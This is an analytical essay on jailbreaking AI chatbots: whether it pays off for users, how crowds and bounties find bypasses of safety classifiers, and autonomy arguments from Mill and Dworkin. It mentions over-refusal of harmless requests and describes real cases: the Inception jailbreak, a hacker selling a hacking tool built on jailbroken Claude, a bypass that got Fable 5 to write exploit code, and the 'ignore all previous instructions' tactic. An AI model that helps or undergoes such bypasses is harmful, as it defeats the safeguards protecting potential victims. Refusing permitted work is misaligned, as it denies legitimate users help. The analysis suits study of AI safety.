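Jailbreaking takes time, puts the user's account at risk, and may make the answer worse. Suppose a jailbroken Fable would save a security tester three hours on a job, and a permitted model would save her two and a half. The jailbreak then saves her an extra half hour. If she spends twenty minutes getting it to work, she gains ten minutes and risks losing her account.

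Often the best alternative is to ask again and truthfully explain why, as the nurse did. That takes a minute, but it works only if the chatbot takes the explanation into account. Weidener and colleagues put 36 of their prompts to five models while varying the general instructions that a developer gives a model beforehand. The refusal rates of the two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while the other three models' rates changed by 27 to 87 points. Nearly all of the Claude models' refusals cited safety policy, which Weidener and colleagues take to suggest that a filter was applying a fixed rule. A user's explanation differs from a developer's instructions, but it would probably do little against such a filter.

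Users can also try another chatbot. Thirteen of the 19 models refused fewer than 7 percent of the harmless protein prompts, so a biologist whom Claude turns away can nearly always find a model that will answer. When the biology filter stops a question to Fable 5, the system automatically passes it to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Silicon Canals complained that Fable 5 could not explain what a prion is without this downgrade, but the weaker model can presumably explain prions well, so getting past the filter gains the user almost nothing for questions like that.

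The downgrade matters more on harder work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that, on an exam made up of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6 percent on tasks that its safeguards handed to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap is only a rough measure of what users lose.

Researchers could lose the most from refusals. Anthropic had outside laboratories test proteins designed by Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with the 10 to 15 percent that Anthropic calls typical in the field. A drug researcher who could get that ability only through a jailbreak would gain a great deal from one. But Anthropic guards these abilities most heavily, so they are probably also the hardest to reach by jailbreaking. Ordinary users' jailbreaks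 are more likely to yield something they could have gotten from another chatbot.

Alternatives are less useful to someone who doesn't know about them or can't use them in time. Someone who has only used ChatGPT may take its refusal as final, or may copy a jailbreak prompt from a forum because it is the first search result. The jailbreak then helps, even though a better-informed user would not have needed it.

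### Access for verified professionals

Anthropic offers professionals a legitimate way past some of its filters. Its Cyber Verification Program gives approved defenders certain Opus and Sonnet models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic plans to add its more powerful Mythos models. Its Life Sciences Verification Program lets biologists use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to professional research, and keeps all the model's other safeguards in place. When Anthropic released the model, it had already enrolled the program's first participants in partnership with the US government, and it said it would admit more scientists.

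For users who are approved, verified access is better than jailbreaking in almost every way. They don't have to find a new jailbreak whenever the company blocks the old one, and they can tell their employers what they are doing. The company also learns who is using the model, which it can't do by reading prompts, so it can loosen the filter for those users without loosening it for everyone.

Few people have access so far, at least to the strongest model. At its release, Mythos 5.1 was open only to a set of US organizations, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit more partners at home and abroad. Earlier, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Newsday reports that when the ban ended some weeks later, Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public but restored Mythos 5 only to US-based organizations that the federal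 government had approved. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, an interviewee, Gloster, warns that blunt restrictions can slow security repairs and "push workarounds into less transparent channels".

A virologist in Lagos may have as good a reason to use Mythos as one in Boston, but she can't get access yet. A student, or someone who looks for software flaws as a hobby, may find it hard to prove a professional need. Verification also takes time, which is a problem for someone who needs an answer during an outbreak. The scientists whose platform automatically sent refused requests to a competitor's model had found a solution that didn't require a jailbreak.

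These programs also don't help novelists, or patients who want to understand their own illness. Most over-refusal probably affects people like them, and it would make little sense to verify someone's profession before explaining a blood test. The August update, which made the filter more accurate, probably helped far more of these users than any access program could.

### The adult mode that never arrived

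For sexual content, the natural alternative to jailbreaking is a setting that adults can switch on. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced one for ChatGPT in October 2025. He promised "erotica for verified adults", saying that OpenAI should treat adults like adults. When people objected, he replied that the company was not the "moral police of the world", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (2025).

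Altman first said that adult mode would arrive in December. That month, another executive moved it to the first quarter of 2026, and in March OpenAI postponed it again without a new date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* includes a spokesperson's statement that the company wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users, such as making the model more intelligent. OpenAI later confirmed that the project was on hold indefinitely, TechSpot reports. In early September it still had no launch date, and ChatGPT's limits on erotica still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

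The novelist who wants an explicit scene from ChatGPT therefore still has to jailbreak it or go elsewhere. Going elsewhere is fairly easy. TechSpot contrasts ChatGPT with Grok, which has a "Spicy" mode and looser restrictions, and many open-weight models would also write the scene. Jailbreaking ChatGPT gives her any advantage its prose has over theirs and saves her the trouble of moving a half-finished book to another service. If OpenAI launched adult mode, most of the benefit of jailbreaking would disappear.

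Adult mode would still leave some people out. OpenAI has been estimating users' ages since January 2026, and some adults have complained that it took them for minors. They can correct the mistake by verifying their identity with an outside company, Persona, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ on Hold Indefinitely*. An adult who doesn't want to link an identity check to an account that holds his sexual fantasies may prefer to try a jailbreak. A wrong guess has also mattered more since August, when OpenAI began moving every user it identifies as under 18 to a stricter version of ChatGPT that avoids romantic language (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

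An adult setting doesn't help actual teenagers either, and isn't meant to. That is reasonable for erotica, but a 16-year-old may have a legitimate question about contraception that a poorly designed filter could misclassify as a sexual request. If that happened, she could ask a doctor or check a health service's website, and either would probably be more reliable than a jailbroken chatbot. But she may have turned to the chatbot because she was too embarrassed to ask a person.

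## How does mass jailbreaking affect other users and later models?

Jailbreaking affects people who have never tried it, partly because developers respond by repairing flaws and making filters stricter. These effects could matter more than anything jailbreakers gain or lose, because a popular chatbot has so many other users.

### What a crowd can find

Defenders of jailbreaking often argue that a crowd finds flaws that a company's own staff miss. Anthropic has run two large tests of this kind, both on filters that detect questions about weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for the flaws they report. Anthropic picked 405 people from 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. They had two months and a list of ten forbidden questions, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak,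 meaning a single method that works on nearly every question in a field. The participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none of them found one.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a similar challenge to the public for a week. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 13,960 people tried it, and 339 of them got past at least one of its eight questions. Four participants got past all eight, all in the last two days, and one of them used a universal jailbreak.

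The 14,000 people in the public challenge probably faced a very different filter from the 183 chosen testers in the bounty, so their greater success may not mean they were better at jailbreaking. The bounty used a prototype so strict that it would have refused about 44 percent of all traffic on Claude's website, and by February Anthropic had a much looser version. The public challenge also told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real poisoner could learn only by following the instructions.

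The challenge does suggest how a crowd can help. About one participant in 3,500 answered all eight questions, so a company that can't tell in advance who will succeed has good reason to let many people try. It's also cheap for the company. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000, while participants together spent over 10,000 hours. That time also counts against jailbreaking, except insofar as people enjoyed it.

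Small teams of experts sometimes find flaws that a paid crowd misses. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it reported that bounty hunters had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first test. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that experts outside the bounty program broke one version of the filters with automated tools and a lot of effort, after the bounty hunters had failed. Companies also use models such as OpenAI's GPT-Red to search for flaws automatically, so a human crowd probably adds less now than it did in 2023.

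### From a discovery to a lasting fix

A discovery protects other people only if the company hears about it, repairs the flaw, and the repair keeps working.

Most jailbreakers have little reason to report anything. A user who wants explicit fiction loses it when the company fixes the flaw, and anyone who reports a jailbreak admits to breaking the rules. Bounties give people a reason to report, but companies pay only for the flaws they care about. Anthropic's newest program, for example, invites reports of jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking. Developers can also learn from jailbreakers who never report anything. *WildTeaming at Scale* describes a system that found 5,700 groups of jailbreak tactics in logged conversations and used them to build 262,000 examples for training safer models.

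Even when someone reports a flaw, the company may not fix it. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, relays a security researcher's complaint in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. In July, he and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute described seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. He says he reported these to Anthropic and the company marked them as resolved. A few days before Anthropic's stock market launch, he tried one of them again, and the same prompts still worked. He also says nobody answered his messages.

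That jailbreak, called Inception, was already known. In April 2025, CERT/CC, a center at the same institute, had described a jailbreak of that name in one of the warnings it publishes about software flaws. It warned that almost the same wording worked on several companies' chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot.

Anthropic does not seem to have replied publicly, so we have only the researcher's side. The company may have decided that the answers were too general to deserve a special fix, since it puts its strongest filters on a few very dangerous subjects. But then it shouldn't have called the flaw resolved. If his account is right, he did everything that defenders of jailbreaking hope jailbreakers will do, and it didn't make other users any safer.

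A fix can also be too narrow to last. In *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, the researcher Jasmine Cui argues that training a model on known attacks amounts to giving it a list of forbidden actions that can never be complete. The 2023 prompt collections support her argument, since many of the prompts that OpenAI had blocked worked again after small changes in wording.

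Sometimes, though, a company learns something more general. Attacks on Anthropic's 2025 filters showed that questions and answers shouldn't be checked separately, so the company redesigned the filters to read them together. Cunningham and colleagues count a flaw as serious if it gets more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in reasonable detail. Testers found 13 serious flaws in the old design in 695,000 attempts, and one in the final version of the new one in 198,000. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up three or four, so part of the improvement may be luck. The two designs were also guarding different models. Still, this is the best public example of jailbreakers' work leading to a better design, though these jailbreakers had permission.

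### Testing without permission

People who look for flaws without permission risk losing their accounts and, in principle, being sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asks AI companies to promise not to take legal action against people who test their models in good faith and in the public interest, or close their accounts, as long as the testers follow the usual rules for disclosing security flaws. Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time allowed the company to be the only judge of good faith. The proposal rules this out because a company could otherwise withdraw the protection from anyone whose findings embarrassed it.

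OpenAI and Anthropic don't give testers that much freedom today, since both still forbid testing without permission. Their bounty programs protect accepted participants, but a hobbyist who happens to find a flaw the programs don't cover still takes a risk by reporting it.

The companies understandably worry that every attacker they catch would claim to have been testing. The disclosure rules partly solve this, because someone who reports a flaw promptly and keeps the dangerous answers private behaves differently from someone who uses them for a month and then calls it research. But few ordinary jailbreakers would qualify under these rules, because most never report anything.

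### Jailbreaks as evidence about control

Public jailbreaking could be valuable even if companies never fixed the flaws it exposes, because it tests whether they can control their models. If strangers can get a chatbot to write something its company tried hard to prevent, the company probably can't guarantee that the model will stay within more important limits either. On this view, companies want to appear to be in control and won't slow the release of stronger models without outside pressure, and public jailbreaks add to that pressure.

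This evidence is hard to collect respectably. The most convincing demonstration would be an output so vile or illegal that no university researcher could publish it, and harmless demonstrations, such as a chatbot swearing at its makers, prove little. Companies could help by letting registered users jailbreak their models and by naming harmless stand-in targets. For example, a company could announce that its chatbot will never write a poem about cheese and invite everyone to try to make it write one. An independent organization could then publish the results, leaving out anything dangerous.

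The company would have to defend the stand-in limit as hard as its real ones. If it only filtered the word "cheese", we couldn't use the contest to judge its limits on weapons. Testers might also need to keep their methods secret, because the company could block each method it sees and look successful without having learned to control the model. But secrecy would keep the company from repairing the flaws that testers find, which is the other main benefit claimed for jailbreaking.

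Critics object that security work should start from real threats, and that a contest about cheese would draw effort to a problem nobody has. They also point out that companies already try to block questions about making drugs or bombs, which are suitable targets because a successful jailbreak usually gets nothing worse than a search engine would find.

The disagreement depends largely on whether the ability to enforce one limit carries over to others. If it does, a silly target is an easy and safe way to measure that ability. The bounty results suggest that it carries over only partly. More than 30 reports contained a reasonably detailed answer to the easiest of the ten questions, but only four contained one to the hardest, even though the same filter applied to all ten. The difference could be greater if the silly target were a poem about cheese.

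The public also learns very little now from another screenshot of a jailbroken chatbot, because companies concede that their models can be jailbroken. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It would be more useful to know how many hours a jailbreak takes and how much information it can extract. The public challenge of 2025 provided some of this data. Participants had permission and fixed targets, and Anthropic published the results, but the targets were real questions about chemical weapons, and Anthropic did the grading itself.

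On social media, a jailbreak can show other users that a machine is writing an account's posts. Day, Jezierska and Woodgate (2026), in *Ignore All Previous Instructions*, describe users who ask a suspected propaganda account for something absurd, such as a cupcake recipe. If the account complies, readers can see that it's a bot. Day and colleagues call this a form of peace building, but they have no data on how often it works, and their main example is an unverified screenshot. The tactic can also backfire, because readers may mistake a bot for a person if it ignores the request. This is jailbreaking only in a loose sense, since the user is overriding a propagandist's instructions rather than a company's safeguards.

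### How far a published jailbreak travels

Almost anyone can copy a good jailbreak that only a few people could have invented. If the participant with the universal jailbreak had posted it during the public challenge, thousands of others could have used it the same evening. CERT/CC found that the same wording can work on several companies' chatbots, so one post can give a working jailbreak to users of all of them.

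*Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. Trim's customers don't have to jailbreak anything themselves, or even copy someone else's jailbreak. The tool may therefore reach people who would have given up at the first refusal, though anyone who pays for a hacking tool is presumably more determined than most.

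Publishing a jailbreak also tends to get it blocked sooner, because companies can read the forums where it is posted, but it can still increase total use. Suppose five people would each have used a jailbreak privately for 200 days, or 1,000 person-days in total. If one of them posts it and 10,000 people use it for the three days until the company blocks it, the total is 30,000 person-days, thirty times as much. Reporting it privately would have led to the same fix with almost no use, provided that the company acted on the report.

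Published jailbreaks seem to work worst on some of the most dangerous requests. When one of Anthropic's outside testers tried 30 public techniques in single requests for help with cyberattacks, Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. A real attacker could keep trying over a long conversation, though. Companies also guard most other subjects less closely, which may be why the Inception jailbreak kept working for so long.

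### The bypass that took Fable 5 offline

In June 2026, a single jailbreak affected every user of Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report prompted the US government to ban foreign users, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July.

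The jailbreak itself seems to have added almost no harm. Anthropic found that many weaker models could spot the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Willison quotes the argument that the prompts worked because they were ordinary defensive requests, like those security staff make every day to find a bug, fix it and test the fix. On that view, Anthropic couldn't block such requests without making the model worse at repairing software.

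Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway. It blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but the company admits that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. CyberScoop expects the change to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defending computer systems.

Jailbreakers don't deserve all the blame for this, since the government chose how to react. Anthropic is now drafting a shared standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for scoring the severity of jailbreaks. The score would depend on how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easy the technique is to find. Amazon's bypass would score very low for what it adds to existing tools, so a government using the scale might have left Fable 5 online. Posting a jailbreak on a forum would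 raise its severity score, even if nothing else about it changed.

### What the filters cost everyone else

Filters block some harmless requests and use extra computing power, and Anthropic has published figures for both. After the prototype that refused 44 percent of traffic, Sharma and colleagues built an improved version for questions about chemical weapons. It stopped over 95 percent of a large set of computer-generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for Claude on its own. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which could be due to chance. It also increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

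Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the 2026 successor refuses 0.05 percent of harmless requests and adds about 1 percent to the running cost. The saving comes mostly from running a very cheap check on every exchange and sending only the suspicious ones, about 5.5 percent, to a more expensive classifier. For a company that spends $100 million a year running a model, the old filter would add nearly $24 million and the new one about $1 million. Customers probably pay much of that added cost, including those who have never tried a jailbreak.

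Anthropic reports that the new filter design cut refusals by 87 percent, from 0.38 percent to 0.05 percent. The improvement is smaller when compared with a more recent filter of the old design, which Cunningham and colleagues also tested. That filter refused 0.073 percent of real traffic, so the new design cut refusals by about a third. Even so, 0.05 percent is only 500 requests in a million, and some of those must have been harmful.

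Refusals rise quickly when a filter has to cover more subjects. When Anthropic used the improved 2025 method for biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones, the filter refused about 1.74 percent of traffic. Fable 5's filters covered far more subjects, and Anthropic's figure for them at launch was less than 5 percent of sessions. A session can include many requests, so we can't compare that figure directly with the 0.05 percent. But a company's decision to block whole subjects probably harms other users much more than the difficulty of recognizing a jailbreak does.

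Anthropic's safety margin is partly a defense against jailbreaks, because a minor jailbreak then gets the user only into the margin and not to anything dangerous. If nobody tried to jailbreak Fable 5, Anthropic could presumably make the margin smaller. It has since loosened some filters, as with biology in August. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 hands fewer requests to an older model over cybersecurity concerns than Fable 5 does.

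Jailbreaking also gives companies a reason to monitor all their users more closely. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days to help it detect new jailbreaks and attacks that stretch over many requests. This includes business customers' traffic, so even a law firm that has never tried to jailbreak a model must let Anthropic store its conversations. Anthropic promises not to train models on the data and to log every time a person looks at it, and it says the data will also help it reduce mistaken blocks.

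Fear of jailbreakers also helps explain why Anthropic at first hid one of Fable 5's restrictions. In a statement that Willison reproduces, the company said that a visible filter takes longer to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden filter could be released quickly and aimed more narrowly. Anthropic now says that hiding the restriction was the wrong tradeoff.

Account bans can also affect innocent people, and presumably did in some of the cases where Anthropic reversed a ban on appeal. The company hasn't said how many of the reversed bans were for suspected jailbreaking.

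### Casual users or a few experts?

If companies use strict filters and close monitoring because of casual jailbreakers, each new one makes the chatbot slightly worse for everyone else. But companies would need almost the same safeguards even if all casual jailbreaking stopped, if the reason for them is a few skilled attackers.

For the most dangerous subjects, skilled attackers seem to matter more. Anthropic says it launched Fable 5 with such a broad biology filter because sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. It also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programs. Anthropic surely has an interest in blaming foreign governments rather than its paying customers, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Professional researchers, not hobbyists, found the bypass that took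 Fable 5 offline. In the public challenge, fewer than 3 percent of participants got past even one question, so a much weaker filter would probably have stopped most of the others.

Casual users probably have more influence over everyday restrictions, such as those on insults and sex. Some of the first ChatGPT jailbreaks stopped working within a week of the chatbot's release, and OpenAI's updates may explain the fall in toxic replies in June 2023. A company has a reason to act on an embarrassing screenshot that thousands of people have shared, even if it hurt nobody. Casual users also trigger alerts that reviewers have to check, which may leave less time for the few dangerous users.

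Expert jailbreakers and casual users also depend on each other. Sharma and colleagues worry most about universal jailbreaks because one could let a beginner get a chatbot's help with every step of making a weapon. A beginner would probably have to get such a jailbreak from an expert. The casual users of a forum may never invent one, but an expert can post one there for thousands of people to try.

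The average burden that jailbreakers place on other users is therefore a poor guide to how much the next one will add. If nobody tried to get around safeguards, companies could probably make do with smaller safety margins and less monitoring, and other users would gain a good deal. But another thousand students trying to get ChatGPT to insult them would add almost nothing to the burden a weapons filter places on other users, while one person who posts a working universal jailbreak could add far more.

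## How much should users' autonomy count?

Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get an explicit story may say that what he reads is nobody else's business. John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of this view in *On Liberty* (1859). According to his harm principle, society may use force against a competent adult only "to prevent harm to others", not to make him happier or wiser.

In his 1972 essay *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin points out that Mill makes two claims. The first, which almost everyone accepts, is that preventing harm to others can justify compulsion. The second, more controversial claim is that a person's own good never can. This rules out paternalism, which means restricting people's choices against their will for their own good. A jailbreaker can appeal to the second claim only if the company restricts him for his own sake.

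It's often hard to tell whether a restriction is paternalistic. Laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets protect the rider, but Dworkin notes that Rhode Island's Supreme Court upheld one on the grounds that injured riders might end up living at public expense. Similarly, a company may stop its chatbot from discussing drug doses to protect the user, to avoid a lawsuit from the user's family, or both.

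### Checking a choice or overriding it

Mill imagined a man about to cross a damaged bridge when nobody can warn him in time. Soft paternalists would hold him back only long enough to find out whether he knows about the danger. If he does and still wants to cross, they would let him, even if he means to die. Hard paternalists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, think it is sometimes right to stop him anyway. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg defended the soft version. He thought that if someone isn't acting fully voluntarily, others may give him information or point out a flaw in his reasoning, but they must respect his choice once it is voluntary.

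Dworkin would sometimes go further. He asks which restrictions fully rational people would accept in advance, as a kind of insurance against their own weaknesses. He thinks they would accept some when a decision is dangerous and hard to reverse, when people make it in great distress, or when they don't really grasp its risks.

A chatbot practises soft paternalism if it warns users or asks what they already know before answering, and hard paternalism if it refuses for their own good, however well informed they are.

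### A story, a dose and a weapon

The argument from autonomy is strongest for adult fiction. A woman who asks for an explicit scene between two invented adults knows what she is asking for and can stop reading at any time, so a soft paternalist has little to check except her age. A hard paternalist would have to argue that the scene harms her, perhaps by corrupting her character. Someone could also object that such writing is wrong in itself, but that objection isn't about her welfare.

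Dworkin also considers how much a restriction takes away. A seat belt hardly interferes with driving, whereas a ban on mountaineering would end an activity that may be central to a climber's life. Asking the woman to confirm her age is a similarly minor restriction to requiring a seat belt. Refusing every explicit scene is a more serious restriction if she writes erotic novels for a living, though she can still write the scenes herself.

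A user's autonomy doesn't cover everything she might call fiction. If she asks a chatbot for an explicit story about a real colleague and passes it around the office, she harms the colleague, who didn't consent.

The argument is weaker when a man who plans to take a party drug asks how much would be dangerous. The risk is mostly his own, and he needs the answer to make an informed choice. Dworkin says that a smoker who doesn't know the risks needs education and warnings. By the same reasoning, a soft paternalist should want the chatbot to tell the man about the dangers and ask what else he is taking. A refusal protects him only if it makes him give up the plan, and he may well take the drug anyway and guess the dose.

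But someone who intends to overdose could ask the same question. Dworkin doubts that rational people would accept an absolute ban on suicide, but he thinks they could accept an enforced waiting period, because they know that despair can pass. He also imagines a board that would have to talk with the person but couldn't forbid anything. A chatbot that asks what is wrong and encourages the user to contact someone he trusts does something similar. If the user invents a story to get past those questions, the chatbot can't check whether he is choosing freely. His persistence shows how much he wants the answer, but it could come from desperation.

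The answer he gets may also be wrong, since some jailbreaks make a model less accurate. If that happens with a question about doses, the man believes he is making an informed choice when he isn't.

Mill's harm principle allows restrictions that protect others, so an appeal to autonomy can't justify helping someone attack people with a weapon. The attacker may be sober, well informed and free in his decision, but his intended victims have not consented. Most people who ask about weapons are not attackers, however, and the principle doesn't settle how many curious students a company may turn away to stop one murderer.

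Mill faced the same problem with poisons, which people bought for useful purposes as well as for murder. He thought always requiring a doctor's certificate would make them expensive, and sometimes impossible, to get for legitimate uses. He preferred a warning label and a register in which the seller recorded who bought the poison and why. Anthropic's access programs for verified professionals are a stricter version of that register. But a register mainly deters people who fear being caught, and it helps the police only after a crime, so it may be enough for arsenic but probably not for a weapon that could kill thousands.

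Dworkin places a heavy burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict people for their own good. He adapts a maxim from criminal law: "better two men ruin themselves than one man be unjustly deprived of liberty". That rule is reasonable for the man with the party drug, but it would be a bad one for weapons, because the people ruined are not the ones who made the choice. Dworkin also says that society must use the least restrictive means that works, even if it is expensive or inconvenient. This second rule makes sense for weapons too. Under it, a company should spend money on a more accurate biology filter, as Anthropic eventually did, rather than block the whole subject.

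### The company's right to say no

Even if the woman should be free to read her explicit scene, it doesn't follow that OpenAI has to write it. If a human ghostwriter declined to write it, she would be as free as she was before. In a similar case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a father who thinks one of his children is bad with money leaves that child's share to a sibling, to spend in the child's best interests. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is doubtful that the father has interfered with anyone's liberty. ChatGPT's users have no general legal claim to the answers they want, either.

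However, millions of people depend on a chatbot, which makes it quite different from a single ghostwriter. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says the company expects AI to become a foundational technology comparable to basic internet infrastructure, and gives this as a reason to impose unbreakable rules only when necessary. When people can hardly avoid a company, its refusals restrict their choices, even if nobody forces them to do anything. But the comparison with infrastructure is limited, because a telephone company carries its customers' words, whereas OpenAI's model composes the answer itself. That gives OpenAI a better reason to care what the answer contains.

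Jailbreaking also breaks the terms of service that users have accepted. That agreement still binds them, though less strongly because nobody negotiates the terms and few people read them. Most people think swimmers should follow the rules of a public pool, even though swimmers don't negotiate those either. The agreement counts for less when a rule is unreasonable and the user has nowhere else to go. Breaking an agreement may also be wrong without doing any harm, and a rule isn't good just because users agreed to it.

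A ban on jailbreaking might even be in users' own interest. Dworkin describes a law against working more than forty hours a week. Each employee might gain by working longer than the others, but all might prefer that nobody did, and they may need a law to ensure that. Such a law isn't paternalistic, because it gives the employees what they want. Likewise, each user may gain from jailbreaking, but if everyone stopped, the company could loosen its filters and most users might be better off. This defence depends on the company loosening its filters, which users can't force it to do.

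Users who dislike a restriction can also switch to another chatbot, which is usually easy for both biologists and novelists. OpenAI similarly relies on competition when it gives developers broad freedom to restrict their own customers. It expects that developers who are too strict "will be less competitive in an open market".

Competition protects users less when they need the strongest models, since only a few companies make them. It also fails when all of those companies have the same rule. A shared ban is the right outcome for help with weapons, but a shared ban on a harmless use would let a few companies' tastes limit what users can do.

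### Who decides, and for whose sake?

Jailbreakers were already complaining about those companies' power when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. Vice's *The Amateurs Jailbreaking GPT Say They’re Preventing a Closed-Source AI Dystopia* quotes Alex Albert, the student who ran Jailbreak Chat. He worried less about bad words, or even poor hacking instructions, than about companies choosing the values of future models in private. He asked why OpenAI should decide what a model can say, and thought the company should at least be open about its values and let the public comment on them.

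Some restrictions seem to protect the company more than anyone else. One of the three requirements OpenAI lists for its mission in the 2025 Model Spec is to maintain its "license to operate" by protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. *ChatGPT Unbound* (Baker, 2023) reproduces OpenAI's list of banned uses at the time, which included exploiting children and writing malware, but also adult content and political campaigning. OpenAI had a strong reason to fear embarrassment over erotica, but it is much harder to say whom erotica would harm.

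Protecting a reputation is a reasonable motive, since a company that regulators shut down can't help anyone. But it means we can't take a rule's existence as evidence that breaking it hurts someone. Albert's complaint also supports openness and public comment more than it supports jailbreaking. Getting one forbidden answer gives a user no more say over the rules, unless the publicity leads the company to change them.

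Baker, a former general counsel of the FBI, proposed giving more freedom to trusted law enforcement and national security agencies, which he thinks might need unrestricted models to find society's weak points before its enemies do. He also worries that governments could use such models to spy on people and suppress dissent. If the state had unrestricted models and citizens did not, citizens would have a political reason to want fewer restrictions, whatever they personally wanted to read. But demanding oversight of the agencies would probably protect them better than jailbreaking.

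### Children and people in crisis

Mill applied his principle only to adults. Dworkin says parents may restrict a child's freedom, and sometimes must, because the child can't yet judge its own interests well. He calls this a wager that the child will later see the parents were right. Adam Raine was 16 and in despair, so his case gives little support to a general argument for hard paternalism.

Restrictions on adults that exist to protect children are harder to justify. A company that can't tell its users' ages may refuse to discuss sex or drugs with anyone. Dworkin calls a restriction impure paternalism if it limits some people's freedom to protect others from a harm that those others could avoid if they chose. He thinks it may need a stronger justification because it isn't even for the good of the people it restricts. His rule about using the least restrictive means favors checking ages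 over giving everyone a chatbot suitable for a 13-year-old, though age checks reduce privacy.

Adults in a crisis can't be identified by age, and some will insist that they are fine. A person could plan for this by setting a restriction in advance. Suppose a recovering addict tells a chatbot in January never to discuss doses with him, even if he later asks. If he jailbreaks it in March, he is overriding a restriction he chose himself. If the chatbot still refuses, it is following his earlier decision, so the refusal isn't paternalistic in the way a company's own rule would be. But few people will set such restrictions, so they can't replace the company's safeguards.

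### Why a phone is different

Phone owners in the United States have a limited right to jailbreak their phones. Copyright law forbids people to break digital locks on copyrighted works, which can include the software on their own phones, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. In 2010, the Librarian exempted people who jailbreak a phone to run lawfully obtained apps that its maker has not approved, and later rulings have kept that exemption.

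The exemption for jailbreaking phones removes only one legal obstacle. Apple doesn't have to help anyone jailbreak an iPhone, and it is free to make the next model harder to jailbreak. Using a jailbroken phone to commit fraud is still illegal. Giving chatbot users an equivalent exemption would protect them from one kind of lawsuit, but OpenAI could still refuse their requests and close their accounts.

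The most important difference between jailbreaking a phone and jailbreaking ChatGPT is ownership. Jailbreaking a phone stops its maker from controlling a device that the user has bought. A ChatGPT user has only an account, and every answer comes from computers that OpenAI runs and pays for, so jailbreaking it gets those computers to do work that the company has declined to do.

In 2024, the US Copyright Office considered a request to exempt researchers who study bias and similar flaws in generative AI from the ban on breaking digital locks. It recommended against the exemption, largely because it attributed the researchers' problems to the companies' control over their own platforms rather than to the ban.

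Running an open-weight model is more like jailbreaking a phone. The user has a copy on his own machine and can remove its refusals without using anyone else's computers, though the model's license may still limit what he can do with it. Owning the machine strengthens his claim to read and write what he likes, but it gives him no more right than anyone else to help with a weapon.

### What OpenAI means by human agency

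OpenAI tries to fit users' freedom and the limits it sets into one set of rules. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which it published in October 2026, organizes the rules around five values, including human agency. As Newsroom America summarizes it, the model should strengthen people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves".

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants puts its own judgment in place of theirs, "risking paternalism or worse". OpenAI says the model should instead bring up facts or consequences the user may have overlooked, such as that they might regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its guess about what they would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". Mowshowitz reads this as an instruction to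 warn people who are being idiots, then let them go ahead.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and that firm limits apply only where people need protection. In the 2025 version of the rulebook, OpenAI put as many instructions as possible at the weakest level, partly to avoid being paternalistic, so a user who asked the model to talk like a realistic pirate had implicitly allowed it to swear. Users could not change the top-level rules, which mostly forbade the model to contribute to catastrophes, physical harm or lawbreaking. Mowshowitz finds that this hierarchy is essentially the same in the 2026 version, although OpenAI's explanation of the top level's purpose now puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on privacy and the law.

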